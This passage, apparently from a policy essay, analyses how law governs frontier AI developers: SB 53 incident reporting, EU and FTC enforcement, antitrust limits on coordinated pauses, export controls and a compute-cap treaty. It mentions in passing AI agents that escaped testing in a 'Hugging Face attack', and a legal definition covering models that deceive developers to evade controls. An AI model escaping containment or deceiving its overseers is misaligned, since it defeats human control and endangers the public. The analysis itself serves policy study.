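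The complaint's title page cites California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which long predate SB 53. Under nuisance law, a court can consider whether OpenAI endangered the public, even if OpenAI's own framework allowed the company's conduct. A general law could therefore hold OpenAI to a standard it didn't set, which SB 53 mostly doesn't do. But a court usually gets involved only after something has gone wrong, and the case may take years.

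SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report the attack, because most of the law's definitions of a critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. One exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour, and only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Amendments to the bill had narrowed some of these definitions to incidents that cause actual harm, so a serious break-in that injures nobody could fall outside the reporting rule.

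The European Commission has mostly asked questions. Its August information requests were the first of their kind, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about escaped agents. Commissioner Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission had learned of some from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said a formal investigation was a possible next step.

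Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers models that are not yet on the market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official said the EU would not apply the rules during testing unless a model got out and affected the European market. On that reading, the law would apply to the Hugging Face attack only once the agents had escaped, when it was too late to prevent the attack.

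The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. The agency can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so a company that misleads customers about its safeguards could be liable even if no AI law required them. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the European Commission appears to have fined a company under its frontier AI rules, so it is unclear how large a penalty either would seek.

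### Why rivals cannot simply agree to pause

Competition law makes it harder for AI companies to exercise restraint together. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines the main American rule, Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements that restrain trade. If competitors agree to fix prices or limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without weighing its benefits. They judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

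If three developers agree not to train more capable models until their safeguards are ready, a court could see this as competitors limiting supply, even if they are trying to prevent a disaster. The legal risk depends on how they arrange the pause. Felstead considers four versions of a scheme proposed by Alaga and Schuett, in which other developers pause work on similar models when one model fails a safety test.

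| How the pause works | Legal risk |
|---|---|
| Each company decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Companies sign a contract to pause when one of their models fails | High, because it limits output directly |
| Each company makes its own contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Uncertain, although independent, objective tests would help the companies' defence |
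| A law requires the companies to pause | None under competition law |

Anthropic's current promise to delay under certain conditions probably belongs in the first row, since Anthropic alone decides whether its rivals have met those conditions. Amodei's call for companies to coordinate on the speed of progress would be closer to the second row unless the government took part.

The FTC and the Justice Department could publish guidance on what they would allow. Until 2024 their joint position was that competitors sometimes need to collaborate. But state attorneys general and private parties can also sue under federal competition law, so agency guidance would not remove all the legal risk. Felstead suggests that Congress could create protections modelled on existing ones for joint research and information sharing.

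Suspicion of a joint pause under competition law is reasonable, because the pause could protect the leading companies from new competitors and let them keep charging high prices for existing models. But companies can also use competition law as an excuse for inaction. It didn't stop OpenAI and Anthropic from testing each other's public models in 2025, and it doesn't stop any company from pausing alone.

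### Reaching developers abroad

A government can reach a foreign developer by setting conditions on access to its market. New York's law covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in the state, wherever those companies are headquartered, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The EU can restrict access to a market that many developers want. The ozone treaty's trade bans put similar pressure on countries outside it.

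This pressure works best on companies that sell something. A developer that gives away its model's weights may have no European revenue to lose, though regulators can still act against companies that build products on the model.

Some foreign developers also fall below the size at which these laws apply. SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A common estimate multiplies six by the number of parameters active for each piece of text and the number of pieces of text in training. For V3, the base model that DeepSeek released in December 2024, this gives

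6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

or about a thirtieth of the legal minimum. Newer models may use more. But a developer that trains on a rival's answers can gain some of the rival's abilities without counting the computing power that the rival used.

Export controls can affect an outsider even if it hasn't consented to them and has no interest in American customers. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These restrictions can slow developers that lack good alternatives, but they don't make them test a model or keep its weights private. Governments can also loosen the controls for reasons unrelated to safety. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the revenue. The H200 is more powerful than the chips Nvidia had previously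 been allowed to sell there.

A treaty could deal with safety more directly. Scher and colleagues (2025) proposed an international agreement that would cap the computing power used to train an AI model. Finke (2026) points out in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that models could still improve under such a cap through better data and methods. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap to hold capability at a fixed level.

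Verification matters at least as much as the cap. Some proposals would give each signatory a way to shut down the others' AI infrastructure. Finke assumes no such system exists, which leaves reputational damage as the main penalty for cheating. A state that expected a decisive military or economic advantage from cheating might accept that damage.

### Countries outside a treaty, and ways out of it

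Finke considers a treaty signed by China and the members of NATO, while some less capable states stay out. Signatories would press the others to join, but they would also want a way to leave if an outsider began to catch up. Under the general law of treaties, an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances can justify withdrawal, but only in narrow cases. Finke thinks that an outsider with a realistic chance of building more advanced AI might count as such a change.

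He recommends a clearer right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. He bases the notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date, which took about four months. If a signatory gave notice on the day an outsider started building, the restrictions on the signatory would end at about the time the outsider's data centre opened. If it noticed the construction three months late, it would remain bound for three months after the opening. The rule therefore depends on good intelligence about construction abroad.

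The treaty's four-month notice period also makes it easier to abandon. The period is shorter than most of those in a set of 86 international agreements that Finke cites. States can also disagree about whether a withdrawal was valid, as they have over North Korea's withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

The signatories also need to decide when AI has become safe enough for the limits to end. None of the earlier treaties Finke surveyed, including those on nuclear weapons and climate change, set specific conditions for ending the whole agreement. A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the final months preparing for a sudden restart. A council of experts could judge the danger better, but governments may not want to leave the decision to it. As a compromise, Finke proposes keeping the limits for a fixed period while a new organisation works out the conditions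 for relaxing them.

The United States and China are far from such a treaty. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping, the US government announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese government called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". An incident channel could stop one side from mistaking an escaped AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country trains.

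### Objections to binding rules

One common objection is regulatory capture, where regulated companies gain too much influence over the rules. Large developers can benefit from strict rules that smaller rivals struggle to afford. If compliance cost every company $5 million a year (an invented figure), that would be 1 per cent of revenue for a company earning $500 million and 0.01 per cent for one earning $50 billion.

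In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). OpenAI may have learned from the Hugging Face attack, wanted to repair its reputation or seen an advantage over smaller competitors. The request fits any of these motives, so the content of a new rule matters more than who asked for it.

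Companies can also use their influence to weaken a law. Before SB 53 passed, legislators lowered its fines, narrowed its incident reporting and removed contractors from its whistleblower protections. Industry pressure is only one possible explanation for these changes, which did little to burden small competitors. SB 53 also requires companies to explain how they use "industry-consensus best practices", which gives the leading developers a say in what counts as good practice.

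Supporting national rules carries a similar risk. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it, so a weak federal law could leave California with less protection than it has now. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, has opposed several federal attempts to block state AI laws, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

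The cost to small developers is a fair concern, but current American laws mostly avoid it. California and New York apply their heaviest duties only to frontier developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. However, a small company can also build a dangerous model, and it would be exempt from those duties. California's legislators acknowledged that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state might then need further laws.

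Laws also change slowly. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over advanced models two years after the AI Act entered into force, and California's Department of Technology will review whether the definitions in SB 53 need updating only once a year. A company, by contrast, can rewrite its framework in weeks. Legislators could keep the basic duty in the law and let a regulator update the technical thresholds, provided the regulator has enough experts.

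Finally, strict rules might drive AI development abroad. California shows little sign of this. It attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 per cent of the American total, according to a report from that August cited by the Los Angeles Times. But SB 53 is mild, and investors might react differently to a law that could stop a training run. A company that moved its headquarters would still face market rules if it wanted customers in New York or Europe. Moving its training might help it more, since the EU does not plan to apply its rules to models that stay inside a test environment.
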